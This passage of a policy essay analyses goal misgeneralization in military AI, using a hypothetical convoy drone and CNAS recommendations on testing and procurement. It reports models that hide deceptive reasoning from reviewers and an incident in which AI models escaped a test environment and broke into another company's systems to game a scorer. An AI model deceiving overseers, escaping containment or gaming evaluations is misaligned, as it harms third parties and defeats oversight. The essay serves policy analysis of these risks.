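| No | No | Incomplete reward and uninformative training | Add the penalty and the scenarios |
| Yes | Yes | Capability failure, if the system misjudged the risk | Improve its forecasts |

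If escalation never occurred in the simulator, the penalty never applied, and training would have produced the same system without it. Someone who read the reward functions would call only the system trained with the penalty correctly specified, even though both systems behave identically.

If the simulator included escalation and the reward penalised it, testers would need to know what chance of escalation the system predicted. With 10 points for the radar and a penalty of 100 for escalation, the strike is worth recommending only if that chance is below 10 per cent. If the real chance was 60 per cent, a system that recommended the strike because it estimated 1 per cent had a suitable goal but a bad forecast. A system that correctly estimated 60 per cent and still recommended the strike was not pursuing the reward its designers gave it. The estimate and the recommendation together would be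 better evidence of goal misgeneralization than the recommendation alone.

Writing escalation into the objective, the fix an official might take from CNAS's illustration, is easy but not enough. Designers would struggle to supply realistic scenarios or check the system's forecasts without a reliable model of how an enemy commander will react, and CSET's review of decision-support tools found such a model lacking.

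### What CNAS recommended

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard methods for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI before they buy it. CNAS wants agencies to treat alignment as a separate problem in this work and makes eight recommendations, mainly about frontier language models. The convoy drone is a useful check on how well the recommendations would address goal misgeneralization in a simpler system.

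| Recommendation | Likely effect on a drone that follows the antenna |
|---|---|
| Build expertise in alignment within government | Specialists would know to ask which other goals fit the training flights |
| Build realistic test environments | Exposes the fault only if testers move the antenna |
| Test safeguards on the assumption that a model is misaligned | Limits the damage without finding the cause |
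| Fund basic alignment research | No immediate effect |
| Verify training data and methods | Records would show that the command vehicle always carried the antenna |
| Buy from at least two independent developers | Helps only if they train on different convoys |
| Support independent evaluators | More people might think of moving the antenna |
| Prepare to bring in outside experts quickly | Helps once the fault has come to light |

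The training records would be the most useful for this drone because they could reveal the ambiguity before any test flight. CNAS proposes cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets, but admits that adapting them to show the properties that matter for trust is harder. Buying from two developers would protect an army less than it might expect, because if it supplied both with the same footage, both drones could learn to follow the antenna, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

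Under the recommendation to assume misalignment, a red team receives the access that a model would have, for example to email or computer code, and tries to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. The team does not need to know why the model might misbehave, which helps when nobody can tell a wrong goal from a hidden flaw or an enemy's tampering.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. CNAS also warns that if agencies refused to buy any model with such reasoning, developers might train models to stop writing it without changing the underlying behaviour. An agency that treated misalignment as one more kind of error to reduce to zero could easily make the mistake of refusing such models.

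### Reasons to keep a single category

Some recent policy writing still groups the two in one broad category. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls a system misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. That includes a model that misunderstands the context and tells someone to walk to a car wash instead of driving, which most engineers would call a mistake in reasoning. A RAND essay on the early use of AI agents describes everything from minor errors to physical damage as AI "misbehaving". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control by its outcome, in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results. It proposes that analysts watch for this with the warning methods that intelligence agencies already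 use.

Broad categories suit people who have to respond before they know the cause. If a drone leaves its area, the operator needs to stop it before finding out whether it is lost or following the wrong truck.

The military systems in the best-known cases were also mostly recognisers, such as Project Maven's, and in a recogniser it is hard to separate the skill from the goal. Training on pictures of tanks in snow would improve a Maven model whether an engineer said it had lost its skill in winter or had learned to look for dark shapes on sand. Arnold and Toner's proposals would also help with both failures. They wanted government and industry to share reports of accidents and near misses, and developers to have a national platform for testing the safety and reliability of AI systems.

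Telling the two apart also takes time. The comparison of convoy drones required 100 flights for each drone, and the Pentagon's operational test office has lost much of its staff. An office that can run only one more series of trials may learn more from flying in snow than from looking for a failure that no armed force is known to have had.

### Reasons to separate them

For systems that choose actions, a single category based on lost performance can hide a failure completely. Suppose a unit's software raises an alarm if a drone loses the convoy in more than a tenth of its flights. Drone B from the earlier example lost the convoy in 55 flights out of 100 and would trigger the alarm. Drone A lost it in only 4 and would not, although it followed the command vehicle in just 3. A monitor for unfamiliar images might not raise an alarm either, because the trucks and antennas look much as they did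 in training. To detect the failure, the unit would have to compare the vehicle that the drone followed with the one the commander wanted it to follow. Even if the unit checked only every tenth flight, the first check would almost certainly expose A.

RAND's 2024 study recommended estimating shelf life, but such an estimate has the same limitation. If the unit defined accuracy as keeping a vehicle in view, A would appear to have years of useful life left.

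"Better data" also means something different for each failure. Ten thousand more flights in every kind of weather, all with the antenna on the command vehicle, would help B track convoys but would only make A better at tracking antennas. To correct A, developers would need flights with the antenna elsewhere, and a supplier could fulfil a contract for more varied footage without including any such flights.

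Armed forces can therefore reasonably put both failures in one category for software that only labels images for an analyst. For drones, planning tools and language-model agents, separating the two is worth the effort, because an upgrade that fixes one failure can make the other more harmful. A contract for such a system could require the developer to list other goals that would have earned a high reward in training, and to test the system where those goals conflict with the intended one. The list would never be complete, but a developer writing one for the convoy drone would probably notice the antenna.

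### Whether any recorded military failure fits

No public record appears to show that goal misgeneralization has caused a military failure. CNAS opens its discussion of reliability with the Patriot air-defence system, which it uses to illustrate failures of conventional software. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot followed logic that engineers had written, so it had no learned goal to misgeneralize.

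The machine learning cases do not fit either. The Air Force's missile recogniser, Maven's models in snow and the robot that missed the disguised Marines all failed to recognise things, with no sign that they were skilfully doing something else.

A more recent, non-military incident involved skilful systems. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems, which it says they did just to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the models seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. On either account, the models were skilfully pursuing a score, which looks more like specification gaming. Outsiders would need the training records to be sure, because it would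 be goal misgeneralization if training had rewarded only honest solutions and the models had still learned to pursue scores.

The lack of a military case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Armed forces rarely publish how they trained a system, and an accident report that says only that a drone attacked the wrong vehicle would fit either failure. To show that goal misgeneralization was the cause, investigators would need:

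- the objective used in training, and evidence that it rewarded the right behaviour there;
- the training scenarios, to check whether another goal would have earned the same reward;
- logs that show the system kept its skill during the failure;
- evidence against tampering or a mistaken order, since CNAS notes that a compromised model can behave much like a misaligned one;
- repeated trials of the same version in which the two goals conflict.

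The trials need not take long. Suppose investigators start with odds of 100 to 1 against the drone having learned to follow the antenna. If it had learned this, it would follow the antenna in nine flights out of ten, compared with one in ten if it were choosing among ten vehicles at random. Each flight in which it follows the antenna therefore multiplies the odds by nine, and three in a row bring them to about 7 to 1 in favour. But the investigators can run these trials only if someone has kept the version of the model that failed. An army that replaces its models every week and deletes the old ones could lose the evidence before the inquiry begins.
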